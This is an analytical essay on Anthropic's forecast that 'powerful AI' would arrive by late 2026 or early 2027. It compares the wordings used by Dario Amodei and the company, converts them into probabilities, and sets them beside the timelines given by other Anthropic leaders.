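# Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and how to judge it

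## What the forecast says and who made it

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, based in San Francisco, that develops the Claude family of AI models. In March 2025 it told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. It was forecasting AI systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work alone, through a computer, on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. The term "powerful AI" comes from the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had defined it in an essay the previous October.

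As of early December 2026, that window is open, with a few weeks of "late 2026" left. The company did not specify in its announcement what day "early 2027" ends.

### The company and its leaders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in January 2021. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* names them: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Dario Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and was vice president of research at OpenAI. Kaplan is a theoretical physicist and Anthropic's chief science officer, and Clark leads its in-house think tank, the Anthropic Institute.

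Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company, elects part of the board. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq after raising $81.3 billion, a record for a first public sale of shares. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the founders still control 50.1% of the vote, and the trust elects four of the seven directors.

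Amodei runs a company whose value depends partly on whether investors believe his forecast. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* made this point about the original essay, which appeared while Anthropic was looking for new investors. Because of this motive, evidence from outside the company should count for more than the company's own figures where both exist. The motive doesn't make the forecast wrong, though, and Amodei has direct knowledge of unreleased models that outsiders lack.

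### What "powerful AI" means

The definition of powerful AI appears near the start of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024. The essay mainly describes what AI could do for health, poverty and government in the five to ten years after it becomes powerful, so Amodei had to define when that period begins. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take far longer, then set the question of timing aside. The definition lists six properties of an AI model, which he expected to resemble the large language models of 2024 (systems that learn from huge amounts of text), though perhaps with a different design or several models working together.

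The first property Amodei describes is intelligence. The model is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. He doesn't say how many fields make up "most". He uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems that carries over from one field to another, and he includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity in it. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch.

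The model also has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard control, and internet access. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, make videos, and give people instructions or take instructions from them. Amodei adds that the model does all of this with a skill exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world. This makes the standard much harder to meet, because it applies to ordinary computer work as well as science. A system that proved new theorems but could not reliably operate a company's purchasing software would fall short.

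The model is also autonomous. A person can give it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it does the work on its own, as a smart employee would, asking questions when something is unclear. Autonomy is the clearest difference between powerful AI and a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

Powerful AI has no body, but it can control existing robots, laboratory equipment and other physical tools through a computer. Amodei thinks it could, in theory, also design new ones for its own use. The forecast requires only that the model can use whatever controllable tools exist, not that they include a household robot or a machine with human dexterity.

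The fifth property is that the developer can run millions of copies of the model, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Training a model takes an enormous number of chips for a long time, but running one copy takes a small fraction of them, so the developer can run the copies on the same chips once training ends. Amodei wrote that the number of copies matched the projected size of the industry's chip clusters by about 2027. In a footnote, he described the speed as roughly what AI systems already achieved in 2024, when they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to be slower, but up to then newer, faster chips had roughly offset this.

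Last, the copies can work on unrelated tasks or together on one project, as people in an organisation do. Some groups of copies might be specially trained for particular jobs.

Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The word "country" covers the last two properties, which people tend to forget when they discuss whether a model is as clever as a scientist. A million copies at 50 times human speed would read and write about as much as 50 million people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his longer essay of January 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine a population of that size appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, with every member much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

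In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeated the six properties almost word for word. The company's version is a little easier to meet. In its March 2025 announcement, Anthropic listed four properties, leaving out the millions of copies and the speed. It wrote "matching or exceeding" a Nobel Prize winner where Amodei had written "smarter than", and it left out his clause about exceeding the most capable humans at every kind of computer work. A model that equalled top experts without surpassing them could therefore meet the company's definition but not Amodei's. The forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" uses the company's definition. Anyone who declares the forecast right or wrong should say which definition they used.

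### Why not call it AGI?

Many people call this kind of system artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI at or above human level across most mental work. Amodei dislikes the term because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has picked up hype and associations with science fiction. He suggests "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead. The Decoder still used AGI in its headline, and Arena Magazine remarked that other people might call the same thing AGI or even superintelligence.

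Judging the forecast by a different term, such as AGI or superintelligence, could change the verdict. A model could meet a loose definition of AGI, such as "as good as a typical office worker at most computer tasks", years before any model had all six properties on Amodei's list. If superintelligence means far beyond all humans combined, even his country of geniuses might not qualify. A claim that AGI has arrived, or is decades off, is therefore relevant to Anthropic's forecast only as far as the speaker's definition overlaps with the six properties.

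### What even this system could not do quickly

Amodei argues that greater intelligence would help, but only as far as other limits allow. He rejects both the view that powerful AI would transform the world within a month of arriving and the view that the world is so slow, and data so scarce, that more intelligence would add very little. He borrows his reasoning from economics. An air force with no spare planes gains little from extra pilots, and a project with plenty of intelligence is likewise held back by whatever else it lacks. He names five such limits.

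- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another because each depends on the result of the last.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have no shortage of clever theories, but they have too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so that tiny errors in measurement multiply. Even an enormously better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead.
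- People and institutions impose limits through laws, clinical trial requirements and habits. Amodei mentions nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but that regulation or misplaced fear held back.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how densely a chip can pack its transistors.

Over time, he argues, greater intelligence makes it possible to get around many of these, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces a slow animal experiment. In biology, he estimates that about one major discovery a year, comparable to the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years after the necessary knowledge was available. He infers that a shortage of talent limits the rate of discovery, and he guesses that powerful AI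 could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. That would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of fitting 100 years into one, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them. He says that these are all guesses and that any of them could easily be wrong.

This part of the essay separates the arrival of powerful AI from its effects. The lack of a cancer cure by the spring of 2027 would not be evidence against the forecast, since Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when powerful AI exists. Someone could, however, claim that powerful AI had arrived and blame slow institutions for every missing result. The definition limits that excuse. Proving a theorem or writing a large piece of software requires no cell cultures or regulatory approval, so a system that met the definition should show its abilities in such fields almost at once.

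### The technical terms

*Compute* is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. In practice it means specialised chips, the electricity to power them and the time they run. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model on more data, or run more copies of a finished one. Much of the case for powerful AI arriving soon rests on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how models improve with more compute.

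*Pre-training* is the first stage in making a model. The developer feeds it a large share of the text that people have written, and the model repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve later predictions. To predict text well, a model has to pick up grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but at this stage it still only predicts text and can't yet be relied on to carry out work.

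*Reinforcement learning* comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and an automatic check or a human judge scores the attempt. Training then makes behaviour that scored well more likely. This works best where success is easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and less well for tasks like writing a good novel, which is also on Amodei's list.

A *time horizon* measures how long a task a model can handle. Researchers time skilled people on tasks of different lengths, then give the model the same tasks. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and the time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei cited a measurement by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, which put the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at about four hours. That means the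 model had an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner or later. This falls short of the definition of powerful AI, because four hours is only a tenth of a 40-hour working week and most employers expect people to complete more than half of their assignments. The measurement is also almost a year old, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

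*AI R&D automation* is the share of the work of building better AI that AI does without human help. That work includes writing code, choosing and running experiments, and deciding what to try next. If the share becomes large, AI systems might build better successors, which would build better ones still. This is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason to think that progress could suddenly become faster than past trends suggest. In 2024 Amodei expected it to happen but to matter less than readers might imagine, because the limits described above would soon apply. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), discussing the October 2026 share filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says recursive self-improvement is now the core of the company's business plan, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it.

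### The questions to answer

Judging the forecast requires answering several questions in order, because the later ones make little sense without answers to the earlier ones.

1. What did Amodei and Anthropic actually say, when, and how firmly? "Could come as early as 2026" and "we expect" are different claims.
2. Do others at the company share the view, or is it one man's?
3. How good are the reasons, above all the argument that models will keep improving as compute grows?
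4. What would have to happen, or fail to happen, by what date, for the forecast to count as false?
5. Amodei also made predictions that fell due sooner, about AI writing code and about office jobs. How did they turn out?
6. Which of the six properties do the best models of late 2026 have?
7. How much AI research do these models do without people?
8. Has Anthropic spent its money as a company would if it believed the forecast?
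9. What did Anthropic want governments to do on the strength of the forecast, how did politicians respond, and does it change anything that Amodei now wants the industry to slow down?

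## Collecting the claims: what was said, when and how firmly

Since October 2024, Amodei and Anthropic have put a date on powerful AI at least nine times, and both the date and their confidence in it have varied. The narrowest version, "late 2026 or early 2027", comes from a March 2025 web page. Anthropic was more cautious in the filing that the page summarises, and Amodei had been more cautious still in the essay it cites.

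### From 2023 to the Paris summit

The oldest forecast in the record was about a weaker kind of system. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reminded Amodei of their August 2023 interview, in which Patel had asked what to expect in three years. As Patel recalled it, Amodei predicted systems that would be hard to tell apart from a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Patel thought this had come true, but he was still unsatisfied because he had assumed that such a system would also automate large parts of office work, and it had not.

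That counts somewhat in favour of Amodei's sense of how fast AI would progress, although a friendly interviewer's memory is weak evidence. It isn't an early version of the powerful AI forecast, because a well-educated person is far less capable than a Nobel Prize winner and an hour of conversation requires none of the autonomy in Amodei's later definition.

Amodei first gave a date for powerful AI itself in *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He thought it "could come as early as 2026", but that "there are also ways it could take much longer". AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims from texts about AI, reproduces the whole sentence. He gave an earliest date, but not a most likely or latest one.

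In January 2025 Amodei repeated the 2026–2027 timeframe in an essay on export controls and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, according to notes on AI forecasts by the researcher Glenn Lockwood. The following month, in a statement after the AI Action Summit in Paris, he added an outer limit, saying the country of geniuses would arrive "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". This is the most informative of the early statements because it gives a different level of confidence for each date.

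### The two wordings of March 2025

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic answered a request from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for ideas on a national AI plan. In the submission, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, it wrote instead, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

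The most obvious change is in the verb. In the filing, the company named a date before which it did not anticipate powerful AI, while on the web page it named the date when it thought powerful AI would arrive. The window also shrank, because "2027" runs to December, while "early 2027" ends by spring or, on a generous reading, summer. Someone checking the forecast in September 2027 would therefore reach different conclusions from the two texts.

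The web page also credits the prediction to the wrong source. Anthropic introduced it with the words "As our CEO Dario Amodei writes in 'Machines of Loving Grace'", but in that essay Amodei wrote "as early as 2026", allowed for much longer, and did not mention early 2027. In the filing, Anthropic correctly cited the essay only for a fuller discussion of powerful AI and its implications.

Strictly speaking, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026, but told the public that it expected this. The most likely explanation is careless summarising, though the error made the company's technology sound more imminent. The public statement was still on Anthropic's website, uncorrected, in late November 2026, well within the period it describes.

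The filing also contains a firm claim that people seldom quote. In the introduction, Anthropic wrote, "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." President Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so the company gave the government a firm deadline about two years after its hedged early date.

### The statements of 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026, Amodei switched from naming calendar years to estimating how many years away powerful AI was. He wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. This again gives only an earliest date, but a few paragraphs later he was firmer, writing that he was assuming "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few.

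In the essay, he allowed that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined, and he wrote in a footnote that his confidence had grown over time but some uncertainty remained. He also told readers that he did not mean to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He was introducing his concerns about AI risk, not only the timing, but the disclaimer is still hard to reconcile with "a very strong chance".

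Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) left out some of this when it attributed to him a "strong belief" about what would come "within a year or two". That wording omits the main part of the forecast, the difference between a decent chance in two years and a very strong chance in a few.

In the February interview with Patel, Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He gave about 5% to shocks that would delay everything, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories there. He gave about another 5% to the possibility that models would master tasks with checkable results, such as programming, but never fully master tasks where success is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

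Patel later asked when an AI would be as good as a human video editor after each had worked with him for six months. Amodei thought the country of geniuses could do that job, so he answered with his timeline for it. His hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", was one to two years, or maybe one to three. He put the chance of it arriving within ten years at "99%, 95%", a little higher than the 90% he had given earlier in the conversation. He was clear that no such system existed yet, and said that people in Washington would know if it did.

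Patel then read Amodei the company's forecast, again in firmer terms than the original, saying Anthropic had predicted that by late 2026 or early 2027 "we will have" such systems. Amodei did not object to the dates. He said the description came from *Machines of Loving Grace* and recalled writing there that "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", which is firmer than what he wrote. But he called it a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

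In May 2026 Anthropic used "expect" again, with a later date. Its *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, describes two possible worlds in 2028, "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived". Anthropic linked this new term to its earlier one by describing the country of geniuses as the level of intelligence it associates with transformative AI, and wrote that such a country "may be close at hand".

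A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was the likely result if scaling laws continued "for only a year or two longer".

Anthropic gave no new date for powerful AI in its share offering. Financial Express reported that, in an investor video the company released on 10 November 2026, Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had allowed 5 to 10 years for such progress once powerful AI exists. His prediction could still hold with powerful AI arriving as late as 2031 if the cures took only five years, but if they took nearly ten, powerful AI would have to arrive almost at once. The prediction therefore fits nearly every date he has given. According to Financial Express, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus only that AI could bring cures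 for major diseases within reach. As in March 2025, the company was more cautious in the formal document than in the publicity around it.

The table compares the statements. Where Amodei gave a timeframe such as "one to two years", the last column adds it to the date of the statement, counting "a few years" as three.

| Date and place | Words used | Level of AI meant | Calendar window implied |
|---|---|---|---|
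| August 2023, interview, as Patel recalls it | In three years, hard to tell from a well-educated person for an hour | Educated adult in conversation | About 2026 |
| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "as early as 2026"; perhaps "much longer" | Powerful AI, all six properties | 2026 at the earliest; no latest date |
| January 2025, essay on DeepSeek, as Lockwood reports it | 2026–2027 | "Superintelligence", in Lockwood's wording | 2026 to 2027 |
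| February 2025, statement after the Paris summit | "possibly by 2026 or 2027"; "almost certainly no later than 2030" | Country of geniuses | Possible by the end of 2027; almost certain by the end of 2030 |
| 6 March 2025, filing with the White House | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027"; "will be built during this Administration" | Powerful AI, four properties | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest; 20 January 2029 at the latest |
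| March 2025, web summary of the filing | "we expect"; "late 2026 or early 2027" | Powerful AI, the same four properties | Roughly October 2026 to spring 2027 |
| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "a decent chance" in 1–2 years; "a very strong chance" in the next few | Powerful AI, all six properties | Decent chance by January 2027 to January 2028; very strong chance by about January 2029 |
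| February 2026, interview with Patel | "50/50" for one to two, maybe one to three years; 90% to 99% for ten years | Country of geniuses | Even odds by February 2028 or February 2029; near-certain by February 2036 |
| May 2026, *2028* | "we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived" | Transformative AI, tied to the country of geniuses | By 2028 |
| June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "likely", if scaling laws continue "a year or two longer" | Powerful AI | June 2027 to June 2028, on a condition |
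| November 2026, investor video | Major diseases gone in "less than a decade" | None stated | No date for powerful AI |

### How likely is "could"?

The two sentences of March 2025 look alike, but the probabilities behind them could differ tenfold. "As early as 2026" gives only the start of a range, so a forecaster who gave 2026 a 5% chance could honestly write it. "Could emerge as soon as" is no stronger. "We expect" ordinarily means that the speaker puts the probability above 50%. If a parcel comes on Friday, a courier who wrote that he expected it on Tuesday was wrong, but one who wrote that it could come as early as Tuesday was not.

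The June 2026 wording is harder to convert to a probability, because "likely" applies only if scaling laws continue. Suppose, for illustration, that they had an 80% chance of continuing for long enough, and that powerful AI then had a 70% chance of following. The chance of getting powerful AI this way would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. With slightly lower figures, a forecaster could write Amodei's sentence while putting the chance below 50%.

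The February 2026 interview is the only entry in the table where Amodei gave numbers, which allow a rough check on the other entries. The check assumes, though Amodei did not, that powerful AI has the same chance of arriving in each month until it arrives. If the chance of arrival reaches 50% after *m* months, the chance within *t* months is 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*). His "one to two, maybe more like one to three" years suggests an *m* of 24 or 36.

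| Deadline | If even odds fall at two years | If even odds fall at three years |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | 32% | 23% |
| 20 January 2029, end of the presidential term | 64% | 49% |
| End of 2030 | 82% | 68% |
| February 2036, ten years on | 97% | 90% |

The bottom row matches the 90% to 99% that Amodei gave for ten years, so his short-range and long-range odds are consistent. The top row is well below any probability that "we expect" could mean. His actual odds for that row were probably even lower, because the assumption gives March 2026 the same chance as any later month, and Amodei had just said that the technology clearly wasn't there yet. By February 2026, the chief executive seems to have thought that the forecast on his company's website was more likely to be wrong than right.

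The middle rows also fit poorly with the firmer statements of early 2025. They imply a probability of roughly 50% to 67% for "will be built during this Administration" and about 70% to 80% for "almost certainly no later than 2030". These percentages depend heavily on the assumption of a constant monthly chance.

Amodei himself gave the even odds in answer to a direct question. He was speaking off the cuff, and at one point he said he was making weaker claims than he believed. Elsewhere in the interview he had "very high conviction" about the next few years. Still, a 90% chance by 2035 means at most a 90% chance by 2030, and "almost certainly" normally means more than 90%.

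### Has the date slipped?

One to two years from January 2026 is January 2027 to January 2028, and from June 2026 it is June 2027 to June 2028. The window moved five months later in five months because the forecast stayed one to two years away.

This pair alone proves little. "A year or two" is a round phrase that people don't revise every month. The wording also changed from a decent chance in January to a conditional "likely" in June, which is if anything more confident. Two similar phrases written further apart are stronger evidence. In October 2024, Amodei wrote "as early as 2026", a year that began 15 months later. In January 2026, he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", and introduced this with "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", as though the forecast had not changed. But over those 15 months, the earliest date had moved from some point in 2026 to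 about January 2027.

The defence is that he always gave a range, and the earliest date in a range has to move later as years pass without powerful AI. For example, a forecaster in 2024 might have given each year from 2026 to 2030 a 20% chance of being the year it arrives. If 2026 passes without it, the four remaining years get 25% each and the earliest possible date becomes 2027, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

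For this reason, the middle and end of the range are better evidence than the start. The middle of Amodei's range has not moved much. He set his January 2026 thought experiment, in which a country of geniuses suddenly appears, in about 2027. In February, explaining to Patel why he would not buy unlimited compute, he asked what would happen if the country of geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027. He was discussing a hypothetical bankruptcy, but the question suggests that he had mid-2027 in mind. His even odds imply a later date, 2028 or 2029. The end of the range has become a little less firm, if one takes the 90% literally, and none of the 2026 statements in the table repeats the 2030 limit.

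Reading the forecast as a range is mostly right for Amodei himself. The date he considers most likely has shifted by perhaps six months to a year since early 2025, and he had said he could be off by a year or two. Powerful AI in 2028 would be consistent with nearly everything he wrote under his own name.

The web summary, by contrast, uses "we expect" with a narrow window, "late 2026 or early 2027". That is a claim that arrival within the window is more likely than not, and it can't fairly be read to include "or much longer". The date has slipped relative to that sentence, since the June 2026 window runs from about three months to about fifteen months after the end of March 2027. The company's May paper is compatible with arrival in early 2027, because something that arrives then will "have arrived" by 2028. But a company that still expected powerful AI within a year would have had little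 reason to choose 2028, unless it wanted a date far enough off for new export controls to matter.

Reading the forecast as a range makes it harder to judge. A forecaster who says "as early as 2026, or much longer" deserves little blame if powerful AI comes in 2032, and for the same reason little credit if it comes in 2027. The statements that can count against Amodei and Anthropic are those that set a deadline: a very strong chance by about 2029, "will be built" by 20 January 2029, and almost certainly by the end of 2030. If Amodei publishes another essay in the summer of 2027 and powerful AI is still a year or two away, the claim that he was only ever describing a range will also be much harder to believe.

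## Who else at Anthropic shares the forecast

In 2025 Anthropic's official forecast for powerful AI was "late 2026 or early 2027", and co-founder Jack Clark repeated it in public. Two other senior figures, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, gave mostly later dates, but they were forecasting different events. By May 2026 Clark also thought a date after early 2027 was more likely.

An official forecast does not show what the staff believe. The AI safety research organisation Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025) argues that readers can fairly attribute the forecast to Anthropic as well as to Dario Amodei and Clark, because the company published it and Amodei leads the company. But its author adds in a footnote that he knew of nobody else at Anthropic with timelines this short, though many people there had only somewhat longer ones. This is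 one outsider's impression, and some employees may keep their dates to themselves, but it fits what Kaplan and Mann have said publicly.

### Clark in 2025 and in 2026

In March 2025, the month of Anthropic's White House filing, Politico asked Clark for an underrated big idea. *Politico: 5 Questions for Jack Clark*, a post on Willison's blog, quotes him as saying "we have this notion" that someone would build powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. "Notion" is weaker than the "expect" on Anthropic's website, and "we" attributes the idea more to the company than to Clark. In September 2025, according to Redwood Research, Clark confirmed that Anthropic still held something like this view. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thought the company was only loosely committed to it. The reader wrote that the claim had been missing from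 Anthropic's posts for a while and that Clark's was the only recent mention.

In May 2026, Clark forecast a different event, the full automation of AI research, which he defined as the point when a frontier model can train its own successor with no human involved (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). He put the chance of this at about 60% by the end of 2028 and, if pressed, 30% for 2027. He did not expect it in 2026, but thought someone might demonstrate the process on a smaller, cheaper model within a year or two.

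He decided against 2027 because he had doubts about AI's creativity. He thinks AI can already automate much of the engineering in AI development, and perhaps all of it. He also thinks most progress in the field comes from enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. But some progress depends on original ideas, and he had not yet seen AI systems produce those in a major way. He mentions Move 37, a surprising move that the Go program AlphaGo played in a 2016 match. Ten years later people still had no more impressive example, which he took as weak evidence against machine creativity. If no model can build its successor by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach to AI has some fundamental deficiency.

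A system with all six properties on Amodei's list should be able to build the next model, and Redwood Research reads the definition this way too. On that reading, powerful AI cannot arrive before a model that can build its successor, so Clark cannot consistently give powerful AI higher odds than he gives automated AI research.

That ceiling is low for the company's window. When Clark published his essay, the end of March 2027 was 11 months away and the end of 2027 was 20. If "30% for 2027" means by the end of that year, and each month has the same chance, the chance by the end of March 2027 is 1 − 0.7^(11/20), or about 18%. Clark's real figure was presumably lower, since he did not expect automated research in 2026 and thought it more likely to arrive in 2028 than in 2027.

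Either Clark changed his mind between September 2025 and May 2026, or he had been passing on a company position that he held less firmly himself. His essay doesn't mention the earlier date. He writes that he came to his new view "reluctantly", and he seems to have become convinced only recently that automated research is near. Someone who had really expected powerful AI by early 2027 would already have expected automated research by then, and would not have needed persuading to give it a 60% chance by the end of 2028. This makes the second explanation more likely.

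### Kaplan, Mann and Daniela Amodei

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the Guardian in December 2025 that humanity would have to decide by 2030, or as soon as 2027, whether to take the "ultimate risk" of letting AI models train themselves (Landymore, *Risky Business*, Futurism). That range begins in Anthropic's forecast window and ends about three years after it. But it is hard to infer from the date of this decision when AI will have a given capability, because governments and companies could face the choice before the technology works well or postpone it afterwards.

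In the same interview, according to Landymore, Kaplan expected AI to be capable of most white-collar work in two to three years, or between December 2027 and December 2028. This milestone is less demanding than powerful AI, yet Kaplan's date for it is later than the company's date for powerful AI.

Benjamin Mann appears publicly as a co-founder of Anthropic, although International Business Times does not list him among its seven founders. He discussed timing on Lenny's Podcast in July 2025, and the episode produced three versions of his forecast. In the opening clip, he gives even odds of "some kind of super intelligence" by about 2028. His full answer, in the transcript *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025), is the vaguest of the three but the best guide to his view. He says there that he mostly defers to outside forecasters, names 2028 as the date on the forecasting site Metaculus, and calls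 even odds within "a small handful of years" reasonable. In the podcast's summary, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, this becomes AGI "likely coming by 2027-2028".

The test Mann proposes is easier to pass than the one for powerful AI, though "superintelligence" sounds more demanding. An employer hires a worker for one to three months without knowing whether it is a person or a machine. If the employer would choose to hire the worker and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed the "economic Turing test" for that job. Mann would say that transformative AI, his preferred term, had arrived once machines could pass this test for about half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This is easier because most well-paid jobs don't require a Nobel Prize winner. He also suggested watching for world economic growth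 above 10% a year, which would probably come later, since he expects institutions to adapt slowly.

Daniela Amodei, the president, has talked about AGI without forecasting powerful AI. In January 2026 she told CNBC that "by some definitions" AI had already surpassed AGI, and her clearest example was coding, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). That claim is about particular skills and is compatible with powerful AI arriving in 2027 or in 2040. Later that year, in a conversation published by McDowell (2026), she told students at Stanford that AI was so far mostly helping people do their work and replacing them in very few cases, mainly in customer service. Her account is calmer than her brother's forecast but doesn't conflict with it, because she was describing the present.

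### How wide is the spread?

| Who and when | Event | Words or odds | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, March 2025 | Powerful AI | "we have this notion" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Mann, July 2025 | Superintelligence, judged by whether machines could win about half of jobs, weighted by pay | Even odds | 2028 in the clip; "a small handful of years" in the full answer |
| Clark, September 2025, as Redwood Research reports it | Powerful AI, or something close to it | Still Anthropic's view | About early 2027 |
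| Kaplan, December 2025 | Decision on letting AI train itself | By 2030, or as soon as 2027 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Kaplan, December 2025 | AI capable of most white-collar work | Two to three years | December 2027 to December 2028 |
| Daniela Amodei, January 2026 | AGI "by some definitions" | Already surpassed | Before 2026 |
| Clark, May 2026 | A model that can build its own successor | 30% for 2027; about 60% by the end of 2028 | Even odds around August 2028 |

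Apart from Daniela Amodei's remark, the dates run from late 2026 to 2030. Only Clark's two statements from 2025 match the company's window. Kaplan's range for the decision overlaps with it. The other dates fall later, although they are for events that are arguably easier to achieve than powerful AI.

Dario Amodei's colleagues are much closer to his own spoken estimate than to the forecast on Anthropic's website. His February 2026 estimate implied even odds by early 2028 or early 2029. Clark's even-odds date for automated research, Kaplan's date for office work and the 2028 date in Mann's clip all fall in the middle of that range. Amodei is still somewhat more optimistic, because he was predicting a harder event.

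These few people are not a representative sample of the staff, and they made their statements over 14 months in which the models improved a great deal. Mann in particular might give a different date now, because he defers to an outside forecast and should change his date if that forecast changes.

### What is agreement inside one company worth?

Agreement among several insiders on a date is stronger evidence if they reached it separately. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader puts the chance that powerful AI is near at 10%, and that an insider is three times as likely to say "soon" if it is near as if it isn't. One such statement raises the reader's estimate to 25%. Five independent ones raise it to 96%, because each multiplies the odds by three. If four of the five insiders are only repeating the first, the estimate stays at 25%. If the company hires only people who would say "soon" in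 any case, it stays at 10%.

The argument for listening to Anthropic employees is that they see unreleased models and experimental results before anyone else. They would be the first to notice AI speeding up AI research, and Axios reported in May 2026 that Anthropic saw early signs of this. But employees all see roughly the same results, so a second employee's forecast adds much less information than the first.

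Clark and Mann both explained where their forecasts came from, and both relied mainly on public sources. Clark wrote that his reasoning came primarily from published papers and released products. Most of the test results he lists come from outside Anthropic, and the company had already published the rest. Mann relied on Metaculus, though he also mentioned that many easy improvements to model training remained. Private results may have influenced both men more than they were free to say. But judging by what they did say, they are well-informed readers of evidence that anyone can check, so an outsider who has read the same papers has little reason to defer to them.

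The founders were also far from independent of one another when they started. McDowell quotes Daniela Amodei as saying that she had known Kaplan and Christopher Olah for about 15 years, that Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish had been roommates, and that she and Dario between them had managed all the other co-founders at OpenAI. She called the group "pre-selected" for a shared idea of what to build, meaning the company's mission rather than a date. But people rarely leave good jobs to make a technology safe if they think it is 50 years away.

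Mann's career is an example of this kind of selection. He decided to join OpenAI after reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016, and when GPT-2 came out in 2019 he thought, "this is how we're going to get to AGI". Anthropic did not exist yet, so his conviction can't have come from its internal data. Selection also affects who stays. Mann said that colleagues turned down enormous offers from Meta because at Anthropic they could "affect the future of humanity". Employees who had come to doubt that AI would soon have that effect would have found the offers harder to refuse.

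Staff also have reasons to speak as if powerful AI were close. Doing so raises the value of any shares they hold, makes their safety work seem more urgent, and spares them from contradicting the chief executive. Willison says he tends to ignore such futuristic claims from AI companies that are raising money and trying to influence American policy. He makes a partial exception for Clark, who has written a careful newsletter for years.

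All these pressures favor early dates, so later ones are more informative. If people the company selected for believing in rapid progress, who also gain when investors believe in it, still place easier milestones in 2028, that is stronger evidence against early 2027 than their agreement would have been for it. Clark may have chosen a cautious number for publication, but 60% by the end of 2028 is startling enough that caution doesn't seem to have been his main concern.

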